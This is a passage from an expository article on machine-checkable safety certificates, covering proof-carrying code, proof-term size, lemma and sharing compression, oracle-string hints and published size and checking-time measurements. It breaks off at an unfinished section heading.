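# The size and checking cost of machine-checkable safety certificates

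## What a safety certificate is and which costs it has

A machine-checkable safety certificate is a proof, or data used in place of one, that lets a small trusted program, the checker, confirm that another program, a plan or an action obeys a stated rule. An untrusted party supplies the certificate and the claim it supports, and the checker accepts or rejects the certificate. The rule must be written as a formal specification, which includes a model of the machine or part of the world the rule refers to.

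In the 1990s computer scientists developed such certificates for code received over a network from strangers. Proof assistants, the programs in which people and AI systems write formal mathematics, work the same way. A proof counts only once the assistant's kernel, a small checker, has accepted it. This is useful for safety work because the receiver has the same grounds for confidence whether the certificate comes from a stranger, a buggy compiler or a language model. The arrangement is only practical if checking a certificate takes much less work than finding one.

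### Checking and finding

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051. The slow method is to try every possible divisor up to the square root, which is about 90. The quick one is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Both methods give 83 × 97, and a judge can confirm that 8,051 is composite with one multiplication, without knowing which method the contestant used or whether the contestant guessed.

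With a four-digit number the gap is minutes against seconds. It widens fast. In September 2026 Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published two factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, that is, the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* The two factors fit into 112 bytes, and a laptop multiplies them in well under a millisecond. (The multiplication shows that the big number is composite. That the two factors are themselves prime is a further claim and needs its own check.)

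A composite number has an obvious certificate. For other claims somebody has to invent one, and "no" answers tend to be harder to certify than "yes" answers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of deciding whether every point in a network can be painted red or green so that each link joins two different colors. If the answer is yes, the coloring itself is the certificate. If it is no, a closed loop with an odd number of links can serve as the certificate, because the colors must alternate around the loop and the starting point would need both. A user only needs to see why this loop makes the coloring impossible, and does not have to know the theorem that every uncolorable network contains such a loop. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred algorithms that deliver a certificate with each answer, and of many problems for which nobody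 has yet found a suitable one.

Whether finding a solution is harder than checking one in general is the P versus NP problem. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) describes it as asking whether a fast way to check the answers to a problem always means that there is a fast way to find them. The question remains open, although in November 2026 AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of it, which mathematicians have regarded as a warmup since the late 1970s (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956 that if a machine needed only n or n² steps to find a proof of length n, mathematicians could leave their yes-or-no questions to it entirely. Certificates do not depend on the answer, because if finding proofs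 became easy, suppliers would save effort and checkers would work exactly as they do now.

### A proof written as data

Safety claims are rarely about factors, so the checker needs a way to handle logic. The usual one is the proof term, a proof written out as a data structure in which every inference step and its arguments appear. About the smallest example is the proof that A implies A, for any formula A. In the notation of Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, with nothing left out, it looks like this:

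```
rule:   imp_i : {A : form} {B : form} (pf A -> pf B) -> pf (A imp B)
claim:  pf (A imp A)
proof:  imp_i A A ([p : pf A] p)
```

Here `pf A` is the type of proofs of A. For any formulas A and B, the rule `imp_i` takes a function that turns each proof of A into a proof of B, and returns a proof of "A implies B". The function `[p : pf A] p` takes a proof `p` of A and returns it unchanged.

1. It reads `[p : pf A]` and records that `p` stands for a proof of A.
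2. It looks up what the function returns. That is `p`, so the function has type `pf A -> pf A`.
3. It puts A in both places in the rule, which now requires a function of type `pf A -> pf A` and yields `pf (A imp A)`.
4. It compares the function the rule requires with the function it has. They match.
5. It compares the result with the claim. They match too, and the checker accepts.

If a cheat submits the same term as a proof that A implies B, step 5 fails. If the cheat also changes the arguments to `imp_i A B`, step 4 fails instead, because the rule then requires a function that returns a proof of B, and the submitted function returns a proof of A.

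In all of this, the checker only looks things up and compares them, and never has to make a choice. The proof that implication is transitive (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C) needs a longer term, with two uses of the rule that derives B from "A implies B" and A, but the checker does the same kind of work on it. Appel and colleagues describe theorem provers, the programs that find proofs, as often large and ugly. They trace this to the incompleteness results of Gödel and Turing, since no prover of bounded size is general enough and people therefore keep adding features. With a proof term, one has to trust only the checker, not the prover. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes on the proof assistant of that name, draws the same conclusion for AI, where the search can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable as long as the kernel accepts the term it produces.

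### Proof-carrying code

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) turned this into a protocol between two parties who do not trust each other. The receiver runs a machine and is willing to execute foreign programs on it. The producer has a program, possibly already in machine code.

The receiver first publishes a safety policy. The policy lists the operations a program may perform and the condition that must hold before each. For example, a program may read a memory address only if that address is readable. The policy also defines the interface, which is what the program may assume when it starts and what must hold when it returns or calls one of the receiver's functions.

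One then computes a verification condition from the program and the policy. This is a logical formula whose truth implies that the program is safe. The computation is mechanical and runs backward through the instructions. For a return instruction, the condition is that the result meets the interface's requirements. For a load instruction, the condition is that the address is readable and that the next instruction's condition holds after the value is loaded. For a branch, the condition includes one condition for each path.

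Consider, for example, a two-instruction function that receives a pair of integers, loads the second one and returns it. Its verification condition is that if the input is a pair of integers, then the address of the pair's second word is readable and holds an integer. Necula's policy contains a rule about how pairs are laid out in memory that implies both conclusions at once, so the proof is very short. If the function instead loaded the word after the pair, the condition would include the readability of that address, which no rule in the policy implies.

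The producer proves the verification condition and sends the proof with the program. The receiver recomputes the verification condition from the program it received and runs the checker to see whether the certificate proves that formula. If it does, the receiver can run the program any number of times without further checks. The receiver computes the formula itself because a producer who supplied both the formula and the proof could send a proof of something trivial. If someone alters the code in transit, the proof will usually no longer match the formula. If the altered code still passes, the proof covers that code too, and it is safe to run.

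A backward pass cannot go round a loop indefinitely, so the producer marks each loop with an invariant, a statement that should hold every time execution reaches that point. The receiver does not have to trust the invariants, because the verification condition requires each one to hold on first arrival and to be preserved by each trip round the loop. If an invariant is false, the producer cannot prove the verification condition. Necula considers finding good invariants the main difficulty of certification in general. Under the protocol, the producer does this work once, off-line.

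Rejection is less informative than acceptance, because the receiver rejects dangerous programs and also harmless ones whose producers made a mistake in the proof.

### The four costs

The usability of such a scheme depends on four quantities. The first is the size of the certificate, in bytes, which must be sent and stored. The second is the time and memory the receiver needs to check it, often while a program is waiting to run. The third is the size of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee the stated property: the checker, the axioms, the specification, the compiler that translated the checker, and the hardware. Appel and colleagues measure the software part in lines of source code, which they concede is crude. The fourth is the computing time and human labor needed to produce the certificate. All four can be low at once for small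 programs under a simple policy, as they were for the network packet filters that Necula certified.

Lowering one of these costs often raises another. The producer can shrink a certificate by omitting whatever the checker can rebuild, but rebuilding makes the checker slower or more complicated. A smaller trusted base tends to mean longer certificates. Appel and colleagues accepted somewhat larger proofs in exchange for a very simple checking algorithm, and their trusted base came to under 2,700 lines. Faster checking can also enlarge the trusted base. Lean has one command that settles a computable claim inside the kernel and another that first compiles the computation to native machine code. The second can be 10,000 times faster, but Freer and Subramanian point out that its users must also trust the compiler. A producer can make the proof easier to find by inserting run-time checks into the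 program, such as a test before each array access, but the program then executes those checks on every run.

Reducing either a certificate's size or its checking time tends to increase the other, but not always. When a proof repeats the same piece many times, storing that piece once can reduce both.

### Proofs, hints and signatures

A "certificate" can mean a proof, data that guides a checker to a proof, or a signed record that someone approved something. Only the first two establish the claim by themselves.

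A proof and guiding data can differ very little. For the number 8,051, a supplier who sends "83 × 97" has sent the whole proof, while one who sends only "83" has sent a hint, and the checker divides to find the other factor. With logical proofs, the reduction in size can be larger. When a missing piece of a proof term has only a few possible candidates, the supplier can send the number of the right candidate instead of the piece itself. Appel and colleagues describe this technique but don't use it, to keep their checker simple. A wrong hint can make the checker give up on a true claim, but it can't make a correct checker accept a false one, because the checker still has to complete the proof.

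A cryptographic signature on a program shows that the holder of a certain key signed exactly these bytes. If the key belongs to a careful reviewer, the signature is some evidence that the program is safe, but that evidence rests on the reviewer's reputation. Necula calls the scheme weak because it depends on personal authority, and trusted people and the compilers they write can be wrong or occasionally malicious. Signatures are tiny and quick to check however large the program is, but the trusted base has to include the signer and every tool and habit the signer relied on when approving the program.

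Signatures are still useful because they show where a file came from, which a safety proof does not, and questions of permission depend on that origin. In proof-carrying authorization, a relative of proof-carrying code that Appel and colleagues also consider, an untrusted client sends a proof that an operation it requests conforms to an authorization policy. The proof can take signed statements as premises. The checker then confirms that the permission follows from those statements, but it cannot determine whether the signers should have made them.

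### What acceptance leaves open

An accepted certificate shows that the program satisfies the specification, but the specification may not capture what people wanted. "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem," Appel and colleagues write. Their own theorem states that a program, run on a Sparc processor, never executes an illegal instruction and never accesses memory outside a given range. Formally, every state the program can reach must have a next state. A program that consists of a single legal jump to itself satisfies this condition but does nothing useful. A payroll program that pays everyone the wrong amount can also satisfy it if it stays within its own memory.

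Those gaps are easy to see because the theorem is modest and plainly stated, but gaps in definitions are harder to spot. Freer and Subramanian list the ways a formal statement can differ from what its author intended: a wrong definition, a subtly different claim, a forgotten condition, and functions that a library has extended to cases where they make no sense. For instance, Lean's standard derivative is 0 wherever a function has no derivative. A safety rule might use that derivative to limit how fast a control signal may change. A kernel would then correctly accept a proof that a signal jumping instantly from 0 to 100 obeys the rule, because the signal's derivative is 0 before and after the jump, and 0 by convention at the jump itself.

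Length does not affect the problem. Anthropic released its proof of the algebraic analogue of P versus NP in November 2026 as a 70-page paper with 73,000 lines of Lean. Lean verified every inference, but as 凤凰网 noted, it cannot determine whether the theorem it checked is the theorem in the paper, with the same definitions and no assumption missing. People have to read and compare the two statements.

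## Why proof terms grow and how sharing shrinks them

Lean elaborates the 73,000 lines of source that Anthropic released into complete proof terms, and the kernel checks those terms. One short command in the source can become hundreds of steps in the term. Most of this growth comes from repeated parts, types written out that a reader would infer, arithmetic done from first principles, and lemmas copied out at each use.

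### Repeated parts

The same formula or subproof often occurs many times in one proof. An artificial example shows how bad this can get:

```
t(0)   = a
t(i+1) = f(t(i), t(i))
```

As a tree, t(0) is a single node, and each later term has one node for f plus two copies of the term before it. So t(1) has 3 nodes, t(2) has 7, and t(n) has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. At n = 30, the tree has 2,147,483,647 nodes. A shared graph stores each distinct part once and points to it wherever it occurs, so t(30) needs only 31 nodes, one for each term from t(0) to t(30).

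Real proofs can be just as repetitive. Wernhard (2026), in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)*, measures proofs from Metamath, a public database of formal mathematics. There D(d, e) stands for one inference: d proves "x implies y", e proves x, and the result is a proof of y. Numbers stand for axioms. The following proof contains seven inferences:

```
D(D(1,1), D(D(1,D(1,1)), D(1,D(1,1))))
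```

With names for the repeated parts it contains four:

```
4     = D(1,1)
5     = D(1,4)
Start = D(4, D(5,5))
```

The proof of the Metamath theorem *peano3*, which states that 0 is not the successor of any natural number, has 2.53 × 10²² inferences as a tree and 3,647 as a shared graph. A computer that checked a billion inferences per second would need about 800,000 years to check the tree.

The checker has to check each node of the graph once and keep the result. If it rechecks a node every time it follows a pointer there, it does as much work as it would on the tree. Substitution can also be slow. To apply a general lemma to a particular number, the checker replaces a variable throughout the lemma, and a simple implementation walks through the whole lemma to do so. Appel and colleagues found that their first checker spent most of its time this way, even though their lemmas and definitions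 had no free variables to replace. Once the checker kept track of such terms and skipped them, type-checking became more than ten times faster.

### Types that a reader would infer

If F takes two numbers and returns a formula, one would like to write `F @ X @ Y` for F applied to X and Y. In the logic that Appel and colleagues use, the application operator `@` also takes two types as arguments, the type of the input and the type of the output. With nothing left out, the expression becomes:

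```
@ num form (@ num (num arrow form) F X) Y
```

The inner `@` must be annotated with the type of F applied to X, which is a function from numbers to formulas. With more arguments, the type of each intermediate function gets longer, so the annotations grow roughly with the square of the number of arguments. Nested types can make them grow much faster. If f in the doubling example forms a pair of its two inputs, then the type of t(30), written out, contains more than a billion copies of the type of a.

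Appel and colleagues had this problem with their specification of the Sparc processor and the safety rule. They had written it for Twelf, a large proof tool that infers omitted types, and it grew from 1,700 lines to 11,000 when Twelf filled the types in. This was a serious problem because people have to read a specification before they can trust it. They rewrote the specification by hand in 1,865 lines, with every type explicit. This avoided having to either trust Twelf's inference code, which is about 5,000 lines, or read the 11,000-line version. Wherever they could, they used the function application built into the underlying framework, which needs no type arguments. Elsewhere, they named recurring combinations of types and reused them across about 250 instruction definitions.

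Nobody has to read the certificate itself, so there the supplier can simply leave types out and let the checker rebuild them. The proof that A implies A, from the previous section, could look like this, with asterisks for the missing pieces:

```
full:    imp_i A A ([p : pf A] p)
short:   imp_i * * ([p : *] p)
```

The claim to be checked is `pf (A imp A)`, and `imp_i` always yields a proof of "first argument implies second argument". The checker matches the two and finds that both arguments are A. The rule then requires a function from proofs of A to proofs of A, which determines what the last asterisk stands for.

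In Necula's LFi format, a simple algorithm determines which arguments the checker can recover, and the supplier replaces only those with placeholders. Twelf's full inference lets the supplier omit more, but it has to solve equations whose unknowns can be functions. That problem is undecidable, so Twelf sometimes fails on a valid proof. Appel and colleagues sent the types in full to keep their checker simple, and relied on the shared graph to limit their size.

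### Arithmetic from first principles

A logic textbook builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor operation, so that 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of 0. This notation is impractical for proofs about machine code, because each Sparc instruction is a 32-bit number and could require as many as 4,294,967,295 successor operations. Binary notation is far more compact, but it still takes 32 operators for every such constant, and each addition needs its own small digit-by-digit proof.

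Appel and colleagues therefore built 32-bit numbers and facts about single operations on them into the checker. For example, `+ 456 25 481` is a complete proof that 456 + 25 = 481, and the checker confirms it by doing the addition. Both the numbers and these proofs have a constant size. The extension took 55 lines of code, which are part of the trusted base, so a mistake in them could make the checker accept a false equation. In principle they could have listed every such fact as an axiom instead, but by their account that would have taken millions of lines. Twelf's more general extension, which handles exact fractions, takes 1,950 lines.

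### Lemmas

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. One proves A, proves the goal with A as an assumption, and joins the two proofs. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that every proof in first-order logic can be rewritten without cuts. Roughly, one copies the lemma's proof to each place that uses it and fills in the particular values. The resulting proof contains only formulas that are already parts of the theorem.

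Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts*, give a small example of the cost. Assume that some property P holds for a, and that whenever it holds for x it also holds for f(x). The goal is to show that P holds for the result of applying f to a 2ⁿ times. Without lemmas, the proof has to use the second assumption 2ⁿ times. With lemmas, one first shows that P carries over from x to f(f(x)), by using the assumption twice. Using that lemma twice shows that P carries over across four applications of f, and so on. For n = 30, the direct proof uses the assumption 1,073,741,824 times, while the proof with lemmas needs 29 lemmas and a total of 60 uses. (These figures count steps. The goal itself still contains f a billion times unless the notation has an abbreviation for it.)

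A shared graph would not shrink the direct proof, because each step is about a different term and no step occurs twice. A lemma shortens the proof because it holds for every x, so proving it once covers many steps that are similar but not identical.

In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found sequences of theorems whose proofs grow far more than exponentially when cuts are removed. In the version of Statman's result in *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016), the i-th theorem has a proof with cuts whose size is polynomial in i, but no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^(2^(2^i)), bounds the size of its smallest proof without cuts. The known examples in propositional logic, which has no "for all" or "there exists", grow less. According to *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, the pigeonhole principle (n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one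 pigeon per hole) has proofs of polynomial size with cuts but needs exponential size without them.

One can build such a tower from lemmas about lemmas. Suppose P holds at 0 and carries over from each number x to x + 1. Let P₁ hold at x if, for every y, P carries over from y to y + 2ˣ. Then P₁ holds at 0, because 2⁰ is 1. It also carries over from x to x + 1, because two jumps of length 2ˣ make one jump of length 2ˣ⁺¹. So P₁ has the same two features as P, and proving this takes only a few steps. Repeating the construction gives P₂, P₃, and so on.

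If P₁ holds at x, then P holds at 2ˣ. If P₂ holds at x, then P₁ holds at 2ˣ, so P holds at 2 to the power 2ˣ. After six rounds, we know P₆ holds at 0, so P₅ holds at 1, P₄ at 2, P₃ at 4, P₂ at 16, P₁ at 65,536, and P at 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. A proof without lemmas would have to work up to that number one at a time.

The growth occurs because a cut-free proof can only use formulas that are part of the theorem. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) illustrates this by adding the trivially true assumption "A implies A" to the theorem for each lemma A. A proof of size s with cuts then becomes a cut-free proof of size at most 2s².

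### Stronger theories

Lemmas shorten proofs without adding axioms, and a stronger theory can shorten them further. Kurt Gödel stated in 1936 that some theorems of a system of arithmetic have much shorter proofs in the next higher system, which also covers sets of the first system's objects. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof in the first system is longer than f(n), where n is the length of their shortest proof in the higher one.

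Adding an axiom can make a proof much shorter. Take a consistent theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic, and consider the sentence "This sentence has no proof in T with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If T had such a proof, a calculation in T would confirm that the proof exists, so T would also prove the sentence's negation and be inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true. T can prove it by checking every shorter candidate, but that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols because the sentence is true. If we add the axiom "T is consistent", we can formalize the argument above as a proof of at most a few pages.

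The receiver of a safety certificate has to trust any axiom added to shorten it. An inconsistent theory allows very short certificates because it proves every statement, including false claims of safety.

### How much lemmas save in practice

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, calculated how long the entries of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, would be with every reference expanded down to Lean's basic notions. The longest, a theorem in algebraic geometry, comes to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. One seven-token entry expands to 10⁴⁸. The library has up to about 300 layers, and each layer roughly doubles the expanded length. The written length hardly changes with depth, and its median is roughly 50 to 120 tokens at almost every depth. These figures cover definitions as well as proofs, so they measure the effect of naming things in general, not just of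 naming lemmas.

AI systems use lemmas less well than the people who write Mathlib. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and measured the proof terms that Lean checks. Aryal estimated how much each proof could shrink by proving every repeated piece once and reusing it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of this possible saving, while OpenAI's achieve 31%. Part of the gap comes from automation, meaning commands that search for a proof and write out the result. Among proofs that use no automation, Mathlib's achieve 86% and OpenAI's 55%.

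The AI-written proofs contain intermediate claims, but many of these don't make the proofs smaller. Intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. A lemma that a proof uses only once saves no space, and its statement adds to the proof's size.

A supplier could add lemmas after the search is over. Hetzl and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this from the list of values that a cut-free proof plugs into its assumptions. In their example with n = 3, the values are a, f(a), f(f(a)) and so on up to seven applications of f. Applying f four times or not, then twice or not, then once or not gives the same eight values from only six options. For n = 30, 60 options replace about a billion values. The algorithm works out which lemmas would produce this shorter description. It can shorten proofs exponentially, but it finds only lemmas of the form "for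 all x, ...". Shortening the tower-sized proofs of Statman and Orevkov requires lemmas that nest "for all" and "there exists", which Hetzl and colleagues left to future work.

### Moving proofs between proof assistants

Exporting a library from one proof assistant so that another can check it shows how large its proofs are. Dedukti, a checker designed to accept proofs from many logics, has been a common target. *Translating HOL to Dedukti* (2015) describes the export of the OpenTheory standard library, a collection of basic proofs in higher-order logic. After compression with gzip, the exported files were three to four times as large as the originals. Dedukti took about four times as long to check the library as OpenTheory's own checker, which needs about five seconds. The size was manageable only because the translator shared proofs, formulas and types.

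The largest recent figures come from HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small logic. Blanqui and Gontard (2026), in *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, translated two of its libraries into Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The table shows their figures alongside some of the library sizes listed in *Dedukti* (2023).

| Library | Format | Size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
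| Arithmetic from the proof assistant Matita | Dedukti | 1.11 MB | not given |
| Higher-order logic proofs, translated by the program Holide | Dedukti | 21.5 MB | not given |
| Set theory proofs from the automated prover Zenon Modulo | Dedukti | 595 MB | not given |
| HOL Light, base library | Rocq | 1 GB | 10 minutes |
| HOL Light, Multivariate library | Rocq | 91 GB | 21 hours |

The Multivariate library contains more than 20,000 theorems of analysis and topology, averaging up to 4.5 MB each. Blanqui and Gontard attribute the size to HOL Light's logic. Its proofs spell out even the renaming of a bound variable, such as the change from "for all x, P(x)" to "for all y, P(y)". It can also take a long proof to show that a function applied to an argument equals the function's body with the argument substituted in. In Dedukti this is a single step, because the checker does the computation itself.

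An earlier version of the translation produced 91 GB that Rocq could not check. Blanqui and Gontard then split big proofs into several files and made all files share one set of type abbreviations. They also made each file depend only on the statements of the lemmas it uses, so Rocq can check a file before it has checked the proofs of those lemmas, and more files can be checked in parallel. These changes cut Rocq's time on the base library from 30 minutes to 10. HOL Light checks the base library in 70 seconds and takes two and a half hours to check and record the Multivariate library. Rocq is between eight and nine times slower on both.

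### Safety proofs for programs

Appel and colleagues tested their checker on a set of lemmas for proofs about Sparc programs. The sample came to 287,285 lines with all types written out, and 4,212,104 nodes as a shared graph, or about 15 nodes per line. Each node holds up to three integers, so the graph takes up to about 50 MB if each integer is four bytes. On a 1 GHz Pentium III, the checker took 9.4 seconds for the type-checking itself, and Twelf took 43.8 seconds for the same proof.

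The size of the proof relative to the program matters more to a receiver of foreign code. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003) report in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* that Necula's LFi proofs are about four times as large as the machine code they certify. In the first system from Appel's group, the proof could be 1,000 times as large as the program, even when stored as a shared graph. A 10 KB program would need a certificate of about 40 KB with LFi, and could need one of 10 MB with the other system.

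Much of the difference arises because the certificates prove different things. Necula's receiver uses a large trusted program to compute a verification condition and accepts the rules of a type system as axioms, so the proof only has to derive the condition from those rules. Appel's group called their system foundational because its proofs are directly about the machine code and assume only logic, arithmetic and a description of the processor.

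The factor of 1,000 does not get much worse for longer programs. Proof size grows roughly with the length of the program times the average number of variables in use at the start of each straight-line stretch of code. Wu and colleagues still judged the system impractical for real applications because the certificates were too big.

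## Replacing the proof with hints for the checker

LFi proofs leave out the arguments that a checker can work out, but they still name the rule used at every step. The checker can often find the rule too, because only a few rules fit any given goal. At the extreme, the certificate could be a single bit meaning that a proof exists, but the receiver's search for that proof could take far too long. As a compromise, Necula and Rahul (2001), in *Oracle-based checking of untrusted software*, had the receiver do the search and the supplier send an oracle string, which contains just enough bits to pick the right rule when several fit.

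### How the checker uses the bits

The receiver writes the safety rules as a logic program, which is a list of rules of the form "to prove this, first prove these". The checker starts with the verification condition as its only goal and repeats the following steps:

1. It takes the next goal and lists the rules whose conclusions match it, in a fixed order.
2. If no rule matches, it rejects the certificate. If exactly one matches, it uses that one.
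3. If several match, it reads bits from the oracle string and uses the rule with that number.
4. It replaces the goal with whatever the rule requires. When no goals are left, it accepts.

Sarkar, Pientka and Crary, in *Small proof witnesses for LF*, give an example from ordinary logic. The claim is that for every y, if p holds for everything, then p holds for y. There are four rules, with names added here:

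```
generalize:  to prove "for all x, A(x)", prove A(a) for a new name a
specialize:  to prove A(t), prove "for all x, A(x)"
assume:      to prove "A implies B", prove B with A as an assumption
detach:      to prove B, prove "A implies B" and prove A
```

The checker tries assumptions first and then the rules from top to bottom.

| Goal | What matches | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| for all y, (for all x, p(x)) implies p(y) | generalize, specialize, detach | 1 of 3 |
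| (for all x, p(x)) implies p(a) | specialize, assume, detach | 2 of 3 |
| p(a) | specialize, detach | 1 of 2 |
| for all x, p(x) | the assumption, generalize, specialize, detach | 1 of 4 |

In binary, the four choices take 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7 bits. The proof term names the same rules and also includes five arguments, most of them formulas.

If the bits are wrong, the checker usually reaches a goal that nothing matches, or the string runs out. It might also find a different proof, which would be just as good. As with any hint, wrong bits can't make a false claim pass as long as the rules are sound and the search engine works correctly. Every step applies a rule, so a search that ends with no goals left has proved the claim.

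### What a choice costs

A goal with k matching rules adds about log₂ k bits to the certificate, so a goal with only one adds none. A proof with 10,000 goals that have four matching rules each needs 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes. Another million goals with one matching rule each would add no bits, but they would still add checking time.

The total number of rules has little effect on the size of the hints. Necula used about 150 rules for the Java type system, and even if all of them matched every goal, each choice would fit in one byte.

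The formula treats all candidates as equally likely, and a supplier can use fewer bits when they aren't. Sarkar and colleagues write choice number i as i − 1 zeros followed by a one. The example then becomes `1 01 1 1`, which is five bits instead of seven. This saves bits because people who write logic programs usually put the most common rules first. On five test cases, plain binary numbering made the certificates 7% to 115% larger.

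### Results for Java

In a talk titled *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software*, Necula (2001) reports that the method scaled to Java programs of up to 100,000 lines. The property checked was type safety, which means that the compiled machine code respects Java's typing rules. Proofs of type safety can be very large, but Necula describes them as mathematically shallow, which suits a method that needs hints only where the checker has a choice.

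The talk puts oracle strings at 15% of the size of the machine code, and Necula and Rahul give an average of 12%. Wu and colleagues later cite one eighth, or one bit per byte of machine code. By these figures, a 100 KB program would need an oracle string of 12 to 15 KB. Lee (2004), in *Lectures on Proof-Carrying Code*, gives a range of 0 to 10%, with a checker of less than 52 KB.

How much the method saved depends on which earlier format it is compared with. Necula and Rahul report a 30-fold improvement, which puts the older proofs at about 3.6 times the size of the code, close to the factor of four for LFi. But Colby, Lee and Necula (2000), in *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*, had already reduced proofs to 10–40% of code size in their system, and they expected oracle strings to reduce this to 5–10%, a saving of a factor of two to four.

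The figures also omit the Java class file, which the system sends along with the machine code and the oracle string, so Wu and colleagues call the one-eighth figure "somewhat misleading". The class file lists the parameter and result types of every method. Without it, the checker would have to get those types from the certificate, which would need to be larger.

### Rules that arrive with their own proofs

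With oracle strings, the receiver has to trust a search engine and its rules. The engine is less of a concern than the rules because, unlike the theorem provers that Appel and colleagues warn about, it doesn't have to be general or sophisticated. Necula's engine took about 800 lines of C.

The rules are more dangerous because they are part of the checker, where a mistake can let an unsafe program through even if the supplier is honest. Someone also has to redo the soundness proof whenever the rules change. Necula had first used such rules in his theorem prover, on the supplier's side, where a mistake could at worst produce a proof that the checker rejects. Christopher League and two colleagues later found an unsound typing rule in SpecialJ, the Java system on which Necula measured oracle strings.

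Wu and colleagues solved this by making the supplier prove its rules. The receiver fixes only the axioms of the logic and the definition of safety. The supplier sends its rules with a proof that each one follows from the axioms, and the checker installs the rules only after checking the proofs. The supplier can then send any number of programs, each with a short hint, and has to send new rules only when its compiler changes substantially. This design added 366 lines to the group's earlier trusted base of just under 2,700.

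They illustrate it with a toy language in which a program counts as safe if its result is an even number:

```
let x = 4; let y = x + 8; x + y
```

One of the rules is that even plus even gives even. The checker treats "even" only as a label to combine with other labels when it runs a program through the rules, but the soundness proof defines an even number as one that equals 2n for some whole number n. The supplier proves the rule by noting that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and proves the other three combinations of even and odd in the same way. A dishonest supplier trying to install the rule that odd plus even gives even would have to prove that 2m + 1 + 2n is even, which is impossible.

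For the program above, the checker labels x, then y, then x + y as even, and accepts without computing that the result is 16. It keeps the labels in a table indexed by variable number, so each lookup takes constant time. If it searched a list instead, the total time would grow with the square of the number of variables. With the table, the checker processed 10,000 declarations in 0.26 seconds on a 2.2 GHz Pentium 4.

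Real Sparc machine code needs several hundred rules, and their soundness proofs depend on about 100,000 lines of definitions and lemmas. Checking a program of 1,816 instructions took 2.19 seconds, while Twelf had not finished after an hour. The checker never frees nodes, so it held about four million in memory for this program, and Wu and colleagues expected to need a garbage collector for much larger programs.

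This system uses no oracle bits, because Wu and colleagues designed its rules so that the first one that matches is always the right one. The hint contains type annotations and loop invariants instead. This keeps the engine simple but makes the hint much longer, at about 30 tokens per instruction, compared with two for the instruction itself. They estimated that using oracle bits would make the hints as small as Necula's but enlarge the C part of the checker from 1,169 lines to about 1,700.

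Their size figures count only the hint, because the receiver can reuse the rules for many programs. This is reasonable for someone who regularly receives code from the same compiler, but it understates the size for someone who wants to run one program once. Wu (2005), in *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, recommends the two-stage design in general, with the checker first verifying that a type system is sound and then using it on each program.

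### Measurements for the full logical framework

Twelf and the checkers in this section express logics and proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF). LF can represent "for all x, A(x)" as an operator applied to a function from x to A(x). LF already handles functions, so renaming a variable or substituting a value needs no separate rules. According to Sarkar and colleagues, earlier oracle-based systems left such functions out to keep matching simple. Wu and colleagues therefore had to define substitution step by step and prove facts about it.

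Sarkar and colleagues extended oracle strings to all of LF, working in Twelf. Their checker finds the matching rules quickly by first comparing the goal with a simplified form of each rule's conclusion, in which every unknown occurs only once. It then solves the remaining equations for the rules that pass.

They tested this on type-checking proofs for small functions on binary numbers, such as multiplication, and on Sparc programs from Appel's group at Princeton. "Search" in the table is the time Twelf needs with no certificate. All times are in seconds on a 2 GHz Pentium 4.

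| Example | Search | Checking the proof | Checking the hints | Proof (bytes) | Hints (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mult | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 6,074 | 47 |
| mult-pos-nat | 5.81 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 15,654 | 169 |
| square-pos-nat | 12.55 | 0.06 | 1.85 | 25,303 | 242 |
| clos (Sparc) | 12.26 | 2.51 | 0.47 | 201,910 | 638 |
| mid (Sparc) | 10.29 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 398,589 | 528 |
| inc (Sparc) | 11.55 | 2.31 | 0.47 | 410,600 | 579 |
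| lint (Sparc) | 12.84 | 2.59 | 0.70 | 441,965 | 703 |

For the Sparc programs, hints are 300 to 750 times smaller than the proofs, and the checker finishes about four to five times faster. For the functions on binary numbers, hints involve the usual trade-off between size and checking time. They are roughly 100 times smaller than the proofs but take 6 to 31 times as long to check.

Part of that slowdown comes from caching, which Sarkar and colleagues used for the first three examples only. Unlike a shared graph, a plain oracle string repeats the bits for a subproof at every occurrence, and the checker repeats the work. Caching lets the checker reuse goals it has already proved, but storing and looking up results is slow. Generating hints from a proof requires the same kind of guided search as checking them, and caching made generating them 3 to 14 times slower. It shortened the hints by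 30% for the smallest example, but by only 1% to 2% for the other two.

### Searching in the same order

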